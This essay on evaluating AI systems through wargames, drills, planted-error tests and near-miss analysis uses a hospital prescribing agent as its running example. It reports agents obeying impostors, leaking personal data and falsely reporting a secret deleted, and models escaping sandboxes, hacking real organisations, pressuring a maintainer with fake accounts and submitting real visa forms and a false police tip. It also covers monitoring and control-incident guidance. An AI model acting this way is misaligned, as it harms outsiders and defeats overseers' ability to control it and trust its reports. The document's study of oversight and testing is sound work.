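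Having people play revealed reactions that a game between two models would not have shown. Three-quarters of those surveyed said the assistant had suggested something they had not considered. The survey must have missed at least one of the six players, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. In an earlier trial with a smaller model, some players had expected a search engine and were frustrated not to get one. Long answers also seemed to put players off even when the content was valuable, which is how the hospital's doctor missed the kidney dose.

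### Evidence before policy

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, called for research on safety and interpretability as language models come into use in open-ended wargames. Two of them, Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, argued in 2026 that such games need an auditable safety case before they inform policy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditable one lets an outsider trace each claim to its evidence.

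*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that simulate whole populations. It says developers should involve the people they simulate, accept accountability for the results and publish reports on how they built and used the simulation. In a hospital game, involving those people would mean asking night pharmacists whether the simulated pharmacist behaves like the pharmacists they know.

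Suppose the hospital wants to cut its night staff because an all-AI game suggests that one pharmacist can manage the queue. To justify the cut, the hospital would need to show that the result holds when a different model plays the pharmacist, when someone rewords the goals, and when the umpire rules a second time. It would also need games with human pharmacists, because the all-AI game tests only a simulated one. If the hospital only wanted ideas for its next drill, it could reasonably ask for much less evidence, because a bad idea would waste only an afternoon.

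Payne's study meets part of this standard because its prompts, rules, code and results are public, so readers can find the incentives to escalate. Epstein proposes that anyone using an AI judge publish a short statement of the judging method, the exact software and settings, how often the judge contradicts itself and how many rulings support each conclusion. Epstein's own statement has gaps, including no human audit and no record of the exact model versions. Outsiders can use such a statement to check a game, but not to establish that the game resembles the real world.

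### Taking people out of the game

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, whereas models playing each other provide data about models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people arrive with grudges and private interests and forget things in ways nobody knows how to imitate. At the hospital, a model playing the pharmacist will not be tired at four in the morning or still annoyed with the manager about last month's rota, which may be why the real pharmacist approves a request she should have refused.

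The objection is convincing when a model replaces a person, but less so when the model plays a part that software would really have. League and Dawson want AI in wargames because it will increasingly inform national security decisions, and a game about those decisions should include it. Rautenbach expects people to keep the final say on the use of force in most cases, which makes it important to study how AI influences them. Both arguments are reasons to use games that combine people and models.

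Panda and Reddie see great potential for models that build scenarios, suggest what an opponent might do, check the plausibility of an unusual move or search the notes after a game. *Stop Saying "AI"* reports that NATO is experimenting with AI-written injects (events introduced during a game) to see how alliance members react to political ambiguity. *Turn Zero* says that AI-drafted rulings are often decent, but that when a senior player objects, someone with enough standing has to make the decision and defend it.

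The hospital could run the dealer game 500 times with models on both sides and ask its staff to pick out the strangest plausible results. In one, the dealer might stop requesting opioids for a night and instead send dozens of complaints from invented patients about the slow queue. The organisers could then give those complaints to a human night team and watch whether the manager loosens the rules. They wouldn't need to know how often a real dealer would try this.

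## Drills and live trials with working AI systems

Suppose the pharmacist in the hospital's tabletop exercise says at 23:15 that she would check all 64 changed prescriptions before the midnight doses. In a drill, the organisers put 64 prescriptions for fictional patients on her screen, let the phone ring as usual and time her. She takes two minutes on each, so she gets through only 22 in the 45 minutes available.

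The organisers can also hold the drill at four in the morning, when she is tired in a way she would have struggled to describe at an afternoon meeting. Because the agent is the real one, it can make mistakes that no scriptwriter thought of.

Two teams that would give the same answers in a meeting can respond very differently to a live attack. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes live exercises in which CISA attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same methods. A SOC is a security operations centre, whose staff watch for alarms. Staff at one organisation spotted the first malicious file and took infected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The attackers read that security team's email to check whether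 anyone had noticed them. They reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations, despite the quick response at the first.

Organisers also have to decide which event ends the timed response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A drill that stopped timing when somebody opened the alert would have recorded at most 18 minutes and left out the next 2.5 hours.

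### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers interact with six working agents for two weeks. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine on which it could run commands, an email account and memory files it could edit. The agents shared chat servers with their owners, other researchers and each other. Participants could make ordinary requests, but the organisers encouraged them to try to break the agents.

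The study describes eleven cases, nearly all of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents resisted. Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners, and one gave such a person a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole message. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner because the display name matched. Two agents told to respond to each other kept replying for at least nine days.

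In one case, a researcher pressed an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could no longer use the agent's email, and then found the message still in the online mailbox.

People also misunderstood what the agents were doing. One owner panicked and shut down an agent that seemed to be in an endless exchange with another, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. This confusion would not have arisen if the researchers had tested the agents without their owners.

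Several of these agents would probably have passed a question-and-answer test. The agent with the Social Security number answered the obvious question correctly. The agent that fell for the impostor had earlier caught the same trick by checking the account's permanent ID, but it failed in a new private chat where it had no record of its suspicions. The report that the secret was gone looked like a success, and only someone who opened the mailbox could tell that it was false. Each reply in the nine-day exchange might have been sensible on its own.

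Developers can now write automatic tests for these failures, using a simulated mailbox and several chats. But people with time to experiment had to find them first. For example, several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist. They did not estimate how often the failures occur, and readers cannot calculate a rate because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The participants were experts looking for failures, the software was an early version, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. Most of the agents' actions also followed a prompt from a person, so the study provides little evidence about agents left to work alone. One agent that resisted a deception said it might be a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

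### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error drill, organisers plant known mistakes among a model's outputs and measure the share that reviewers catch. Suppose five pharmacists each review 20 of an AI agent's prescriptions a day. Over 20 days they see 2,000, including 40 in which the hospital has planted a wrong dose. If they catch 12 of those 40, their detection rate is 30%.

With only 40 errors, the true rate could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, runs from 18% to 45%. It treats the 40 results as independent, but one careful pharmacist may have made most of the catches. If the 40 results were therefore only as informative as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to 15–52%. The hospital can be fairly confident that its pharmacists miss at least about half of these errors, but it could not tell from a second drill of the same size whether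 a new screen had raised the rate from 30% to 40%.

The hospital also needs to count how often the pharmacists query correct prescriptions, since someone who queried everything would catch all 40 errors.

The catch rate can help estimate how many real errors get through. If the pharmacists caught three real errors in the same period, a 30% rate would imply about ten in total, seven of them missed. Using the first interval, the total could be from about 7 to 17, before allowing for chance variation in the number caught. The calculation also requires the planted errors to be as hard to spot as the real ones, and they may well be easier. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on planted contradictions. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text.

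The type of error planted also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a hospital that tests its pharmacists only by adding an extra zero to a dose will not learn whether they notice a missing warning.

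*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on people's approval pushes a model towards producing work that looks correct. It would therefore make sense to copy the agent's own past mistakes, though these are a biased sample because the hospital knows only about the ones somebody caught.

### Doctors, baggage screeners and AI companies

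In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. It also reports that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so asking doctors about safety would have been a poor substitute for testing whether they caught the errors.

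Doctors catch some AI errors easily. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a model's draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the false details, and the one who left them in was the least experienced. This is only one error, and a treatment that never took place is probably easier to notice than a subtly wrong sentence.

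Many airports test screeners during ordinary work by projecting images of fictional weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Managers use the results to measure performance, and screeners get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The method also makes threats appear more often, which changes how people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets appear in 2% of images rather than 50%, people detect a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects in each image.

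A drill can therefore improve the performance it measures. If the hospital's agent makes one serious mistake in every 200 prescriptions, a set of 2,000 contains about ten real errors, and planting 40 more raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. In Biro and colleagues' study, 22% of the drafts the doctors reviewed contained errors. That high rate may have made the doctors more alert than they would be at work, although they also knew that no patient would receive the replies.

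Knowing about the drill has a similar effect. If the hospital announces that it will start planting errors on Monday, the pharmacists will read more carefully on Monday. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how well people detect errors in practice for this reason. Complete secrecy would give a more natural result once, but staff who later found out might feel tricked and treat every strange prescription as another trap. It is better to tell them that planted errors will appear all year, without saying when, and that nobody will be disciplined for missing one. The pharmacists will still be more careful than they would be without the drill, but if the hospital never stops planting errors, that extra care becomes part of their ordinary work.

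Organisers should also record what reviewers looked at. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial summaries, some with one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment involved no people, but it separates errors missed because the reviewer didn't look from errors missed despite looking, and that distinction matters for people too. A pharmacist who never opened the blood results probably needs more time or a better screen, while one who opened them and approved the wrong dose may need training.

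Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to plant flaws in the work of their internal agents. They know of no published test that does this to the companies' human reviewers, although Apollo has tested some of the automated monitors. They propose measuring the share of flaws that gets past both monitors and people. This is the right measure because few problems reach a person. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. If a company's monitors flagged 90% of planted flaws, filters sent 10% of those to a person, and people caught 80% of what they saw, the company would catch about 7% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8), but a drill on the reviewers alone would have measured 80%.

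### Choosing what to exercise

Drills take up staff time, so a hospital can test only a few situations. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a structured way to choose them. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as wrong doses that nobody can stop. They then draw a diagram showing what each person or system directs and what information it gets back. At the hospital, the night manager directs the IT officer, who can suspend the agent. The agent directs the doses, and the pharmacist is supposed to learn what it has done from its log and alerts.

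For each instruction in the diagram, such as "suspend the agent", the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or end it too soon.

| Suspending the agent is unsafe if someone ... | Hospital example | Suitable exercise |
|---|---|---|
| withholds it | The agent is halving doses by mistake, and nobody stops it | Drill with planted errors |
| gives it | The agent was right, and one doctor now has forty blood results to read | Drill in which the agent is working properly |
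| mistimes it | The order comes after the midnight doses | Timed drill |
| ends it too soon | IT restarts the agent before anyone has found the fault | Tabletop exercise on who may approve a restart |

The analysis depends on an accurate diagram. If everyone wrongly believes that the pharmacy reads its email at night, nobody will question the arrow from the supplier's warning to the pharmacist.

A wargame can test whether the analysts missed something. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a game run at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA and includes deliberate attacks among the causes of unsafe instructions. In the game, a drone swarm with one human operator guarded a military base. The blue team used the analysis to predict attacks and choose defences.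 The red team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of the analysis to plan attacks.

Red devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one successful attack, Red used ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from the real intruders. The drone was investigating anything unclear, as its designers intended, so testing whether its vision model recognised people would not have exposed the problem.

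As in any wargame, these figures are not success rates for real attacks. No second pair of teams played without STPA-Sec, so another method might have found as much. The game helped sort the attacks. Blue's identification tags defeated an attempt to disguise intruders as friendly troops. The teams could not settle whether specially patterned patches would hide intruders from the vision model, and Walsh and colleagues marked that attack for practical testing. Another attack, which flooded the operator with alerts from several drones at once, would be a good candidate for a drill because its success depends on how many alerts one person can handle.

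### Protecting outsiders

The more realistic a live exercise is, the more ways it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on isolated machines, but the email accounts were real. A researcher posing as an agent's owner got it to send a fabricated accusation to its whole mailing list and beyond. Other organisations have had worse accidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

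Cutting an agent off from the internet during a drill prevents most of the harm it could do, but testers then can't see what it would do with a connection. Imitation websites and mailboxes restore some realism, though an agent may detect that they are fake. A hospital can increase realism in stages. It could start with a copy of its prescribing system and fictional patients. Next, the agent could read real records and recommend doses that nobody sees until after treatment. This would reveal many of its errors without endangering anyone, but not how doctors react to its advice. The hospital would run a live trial only after these stages, on one ward, with limits on the drugs the agent may change and a person on duty who can stop it.

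Planted errors need a safeguard too, because the pharmacists in the example missed 28 of them. The hospital can plant them only in the records of fictional patients, or have a second pharmacist keep a list of the errors and cancel each one before the drug leaves the dispensary. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means "this is real", in case a patient collapses during a drill.

The US government addressed both drills and their dangers in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says some may also apply to those that deploy them. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI.) The document advises organisations to run drills and simulations of incidents in which agents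 take significant, uninstructed actions that break the limits set for them. The drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but the recommendation doesn't specify how often to hold them or what counts as passing.

The guidance also recommends that both people and AI systems attack an organisation's controls before the organisation relies on them. It would allow AI attackers only where actions outside their instructions could not harm critical systems. Under that rule, the hospital could use an AI attacker against a copy of its prescribing system, but not against the network that runs its infusion pumps.

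## Near misses: what counts as one and what it shows

A hospital that can run only a few drills a year can also study the mistakes that people catch during ordinary work. Suppose its AI agent doubles a dose and the pharmacist approves the change, but the nurse notices and phones the doctor before giving the drug, so the patient is not harmed. Most people would call this a near miss, but the organisations that collect such events differ on what counts as one.

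### Definitions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, calls an event an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, badly damages the aircraft or leaves it missing. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety, and a serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident. According to ICAO, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. A hospital would therefore call many aviation incidents near misses.

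The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which developing or using an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Its 2024 paper on terminology defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Hazards therefore include the dose that the nurse caught, but also a badly designed screen that has not yet misled anyone.

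The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on press reports, puts the nurse's catch in the same category as an overdose. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. It proposes a second category, the issue, for alleged harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The badly designed screen would be an issue. The database needed this category for cases such as facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. It had received at least nine reports about the checkpoints, but none identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else.

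In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA sort events by whether an agent stayed within its limits. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, including implicit ones. Such actions can be an incident even if they affect no outsider. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

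The same event can therefore be a near miss for harm but an incident for control. If the hospital's agent got round its ban on changing insulin doses and the nurse caught the change, the patient would be safe, but the agent would already have broken its limits. Harm can also occur without a control incident. An agent that follows every rule might halve a dose because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, and the patient might die. Under the guidance, an agent also counts as instructed if an attacker directs it. If a drug dealer hid a command in a prescription request and the agent obeyed, the attack would be the primary cause, and the hospital would have a more familiar kind of security problem.

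A blocked attempt is the clearest example of a control near-miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found that models had exploited mistakes in the setup of their sandboxes (isolated test environments) without compromising any outside system. Those cases are harder to classify, because the models may already have broken an implicit limit by exploiting the mistakes.

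According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software maintainer during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the evaluation. The institute called the event a serious incident, although it reported no real-world harm. Under the OECD's definition, it would probably be a hazard rather than an incident.

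### A visa form and a murder tip

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a good test of these definitions. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

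In the other case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip meant for Philadelphia police, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

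| Definition | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's categories, by analogy | Incident, not an accident | Incident, not an accident |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident, if they count as near harm | Incident, if it counts as near harm |
| US guidance on control | Incident | Probably an incident |

Hoefer reads the visa case as a control incident because the model left its practice environment for a live government process. The police case is less clear. Anthropic had asked for tasks on real pages and had not banned forms, so the model arguably did what it was told. But the US guidance covers implicit policies, and few employers would think they had to tell staff not to invent evidence in a murder case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies this kind of behaviour as submitting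 a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have.

Both cases had minimal real-world impact, as Anthropic says, but it matters what stopped the harm. A barrier is anything, human or technical, that can stop an error from causing harm. In the visa case, the practice form was a barrier meant to keep the model away from the real form, and it failed when it didn't load. The model's own judgement was another barrier, and it failed too. The State Department's process was still in place, and it normally requires applicants to pay a fee and attend an interview, so a computer program would have struggled to get a visa even with a complete form. The department created these protections deliberately, but for human applicants. The missing answers may also have helped, but that was luck, because nobody had designed the model to leave its applications unfinished.

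The spam filter in Philadelphia also did its job, but it looks like a weaker barrier because it only had to deal with one vague message. Had the model invented a car, a time and a street corner, the tip might have reached a detective, who could have lost a day on it or begun to suspect an innocent driver. The police could check whether the filter worked by design or by luck by sending a copy of it 100 invented tips, some vague and some detailed. If it stopped nearly all of them, they could rely on it, but if it stopped only the vague ones, July's result depended on how the model happened to word its message.

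The 20 visa applications were probably not independent tests of the department's process. If the same broken practice form led to each one and each was incomplete in the same way, they amount to something closer to a single attempt. For the AI Incident Database, McGregor and colleagues call such a repeat a variant, meaning an incident that shares its causes, its kind of harm and its AI system with a known incident. If the applications had been independent and the process had stopped all 20, a failure rate above about 14% would be unlikely, because a barrier with that rate would stop 20 in a row only 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A single success is very weak evidence that a barrier works, since even one that fails half the time would stop a single attempt half the time.

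In both cases the last barrier belonged to an outside organisation. Anthropic had not arranged for the State Department or the Philadelphia police to catch its model's mistakes, and the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. Either organisation could have changed its website without realising it was removing a protection.

### Some barriers failed and one held

A near miss shows both that some barriers failed and that one held. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, a paper on how organisations learn from rare events, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) pointed out that each time a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can cope with it. They suggested that an organisation with very few accidents can still learn by studying single events in detail, from several points of view, and by treating events that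 almost happened as part of its history. They also warned that people can agree on a wrong lesson. One near miss can support several interpretations, and people may settle on the one they like best.

Arithmetic can settle part of the ambiguity. Suppose a wrong dose has to pass a software check, a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches a patient. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, one wrong dose in 1,000 gets through (0.1³). Once the software and the pharmacist have both failed, the chance rises to one in ten because only the nurse is left. The wrong dose is then 100 times more likely to reach the patient than when the agent made its mistake, even though all three checks are as reliable as the hospital believed.

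The hospital will rarely know the failure rates so exactly. Suppose it thinks that each barrier is equally likely to be a good one that fails 10% of the time or a poor one that fails 50% of the time. Its best estimate for each is then 30%, which gives a 2.7% chance that the next wrong dose reaches a patient. Now suppose the software and the pharmacist let a wrong dose through and the nurse stops it. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability from new evidence, the estimated failure rate rises to about 43% for the software and for the pharmacist, and falls to about 24% for the nurse. Multiplying these estimates raises the chance that the next wrong dose reaches a patient to 4.6%. The near miss should therefore reduce the hospital's confidence in the system as a whole, even though it is evidence that the nurse is reliable.

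That result depends on what the hospital knew beforehand. If years of data had already established how often the software and the pharmacist fail, the hospital would learn nothing new about them from these failures. It would learn only from the nurse's success, which would lower its estimate of the risk. A near miss is therefore most worrying when nobody has measured how often the barriers involved fail, as is usually the case with a new AI agent.

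### Why near misses reassure people

Near misses often reassure people more than this arithmetic justifies. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argues that managers judge them as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a fictional uncrewed space mission. His decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and far above the one whose mission failed.

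In a second experiment, participants controlled a fictional Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when forecasters expected a severe storm. Driving through a storm carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley also told one group about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

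Three safe trips in a row would give the drivers only weak evidence against the 40% figure, because even at that risk all three would be safe about 22% of the time (0.6³). Both groups still gave 40% as the risk, but the near-miss group was more comfortable with it. Asking a hospital manager to estimate the risk after a near miss may therefore fail to reveal that the manager has become more willing to take it.

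In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Most of these decisions were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in real workplaces is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that the wording of a near-miss report matters. "The nurse identified and corrected the dose" and "the patient was one phone call from a double dose" describe the same incident, but the second would probably lead to more action, though a manager couldn't determine the actual risk from either.

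### A shared cause

The figure of one in 1,000 depends on the three barriers failing independently. Suppose instead that 1% of the time, the hospital's computer attaches another patient's blood result to the chart. The software, the pharmacist and the nurse all consult that chart, so the wrong dose looks right to all three. The other 99% of the time, each barrier fails one time in ten, as before.

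| Out of 10,000 wrong doses | Independent barriers | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops | 9,000 | 8,910 |
| The pharmacist stops | 900 | 891 |
| The nurse stops | 90 | 89 |
| Reach the patient | 10 | 110 |

Eleven times as many wrong doses reach patients, although each barrier's failure rate, tested alone, would rise only from 10% to 10.9%. Once the software and the pharmacist have failed, the nurse has about a 55% chance of failing too, because two failures in a row now suggest that the chart itself may be wrong.

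In the third row, the nurse stops 90 wrong doses in one hospital and 89 in the other, so their near-miss records look almost the same. When the shared cause is present, nobody catches the error and there is no near miss to study. A hospital that calculated its risk only from the doses its staff caught would be roughly right if its barriers were independent, but would underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven if they shared this cause. It would also need to look at actual overdoses, or run a drill with a wrong blood result on the chart.

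Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents with a shared cause of this sort, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner. According to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Two apparent barriers, the network block and the models' restraint, therefore failed together. The missing block let the models reach real computers, and the false instruction gave them a reason to treat those computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also run the models without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is standard for such tests. Multiplying the two barriers' failure rates would have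 greatly underestimated the risk.

AI makes it more likely that several barriers will fail for the same reason. A hospital may add a second AI model to check the first and count it as another barrier. But the two models will tend to miss the same errors if they came from the same company, or if the second reads the first one's summary instead of the original blood test. A human reviewer who reads only the summary has the same problem.

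### Scoring precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which began in 1979, measures how close a near miss came to damaging a reactor core. Analysts use a computer model of the power plant that includes each pump, valve and operator action that could prevent core damage, with its usual chance of failing. They mark everything that failed in the real event as failed, and leave everything that worked with its usual chance of failing. The model then calculates the probability that such an event would go on to damage the core.

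A pump gets no extra credit for happening to start that day. This rule handles the ambiguity of near misses quite well, since it counts the failures as facts but allows that the successes could have gone differently. An event that scores at least one in a million is generally a precursor, and one that scores at least one in 1,000 is a significant precursor.

The commission also scores conditions in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, and only a thin inner lining was still containing the cooling water. The commission put the added risk at about six in 1,000, well above the threshold for a significant precursor, even though the reactor had been producing electricity as usual.

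A hospital could score a vacant post in the same way. Suppose the agent makes one serious mistake a night, the three barriers, one of which is the night pharmacist, each fail independently one time in ten, and the pharmacist's post is vacant for 30 nights. The chance of at least one mistake reaching a patient in that time is about 26%, compared with about 3% if the post were filled. The vacancy therefore adds 23 percentage points of risk, even if no patient is harmed and nobody reports a near miss.

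A hospital can also add up the scores of its near misses. If it had three in a year, and the chances of each ending in an overdose were 30%, 30% and 5%, it should have expected about 0.65 overdoses from events of that kind. The total is more informative than a count of three, but it depends on the hospital hearing about every near miss, and people report only some of them.

The harder problem for AI is modelling the system. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on pumps that change little from year to year, while an AI supplier can replace its AI model overnight. Some of the figures could come from drills. In the hospital's planted-error drill, pharmacists missed 28 of 40 wrong doses, so an analyst could start with a failure rate of 70% for that barrier and show how the score changes across the rate's uncertainty interval. For other barriers, analysts may have only guesses. Nobody could score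 the visa case properly without knowing how often the State Department acts on incomplete applications. And if analysts don't know that all three checks use the same chart, they will treat the checks as independent and the score will be too low. Rough scores could still help a hospital choose which near misses to investigate first, because estimates can be quite inaccurate and still distinguish a probability of one in ten from one in 10,000.

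### Heinrich's ratio

A cruder way to estimate accidents from near misses is to assume that the two occur in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed the best-known version in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He wrote that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers have often drawn this as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the number of no-injury accidents will also reduce the number of major injuries.

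Heinrich's figures have a weak basis. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed his work in 2011, could not trace the original records and questioned how Heinrich could have counted accidents that injured nobody. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million reported accidents and found a different ratio, with 600 near misses for each serious injury. Because the two studies used different definitions, their ratios would be expected to differ, so neither can be a constant.

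The barrier arithmetic also gives no reason to expect a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. With independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, the nurse stops nine wrong doses for every one that reaches a patient. If she failed one time in 100 instead, the ratio would be 99 to one. With the shared cause, she stops fewer than one for each that gets through. In that last case, a hospital would have 89 near misses and 110 overdoses, but if it assumed the nine-to-one ratio, it would estimate only about ten overdoses from those near misses.

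The mix of dangers matters as well. Late paracetamol is common and almost never kills anyone, while a tenfold insulin overdose is rare and often serious. A hospital could eliminate 290 of every 300 minor events by giving paracetamol on time and leave its insulin deaths unchanged. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Preventing falls does little to prevent that kind of accident, but an independent panel that investigated the company's safety culture found that BP had wrongly taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

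Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in the Finnish construction industry were more common when other accidents were fewer. Fatal accidents may have had different causes from minor ones, or people may have stopped reporting the minor ones. Either explanation would make the number of minor accidents a poor guide to the number of deaths.

Defenders of near-miss reporting need only claim that near misses and accidents often have the same causes, so that fixing the cause of one helps to prevent the other. This is a weaker claim than that the two occur in a fixed ratio. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) tested it on British railways by comparing how often 21 types of cause appeared in near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people. Only three types differed significantly. A study with too few events can miss real differences, but the result gives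 some support to studying near misses for their causes without using their number to forecast accidents.

The distinction matters for the forms that Claude submitted. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins to real systems. If persistence also contributed to those break-ins, the new training might help prevent more of them. But the four break-ins also depended on a false instruction and a network connection that should not have existed. A model that stops when a form fails to load could still attack a real computer that it has been told is simulated.

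## Tracing the causes of an incident

A near miss has to be traced to its causes in enough detail to show what should change. After the nurse caught the doubled dose that the pharmacist had approved, most of the hospital's staff probably had an explanation within hours. Some would say that the agent had misread the chart, and others that the pharmacist hadn't been paying attention. Either could be true, but the hospital couldn't work out from either one what to change.

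### From records to recommendations

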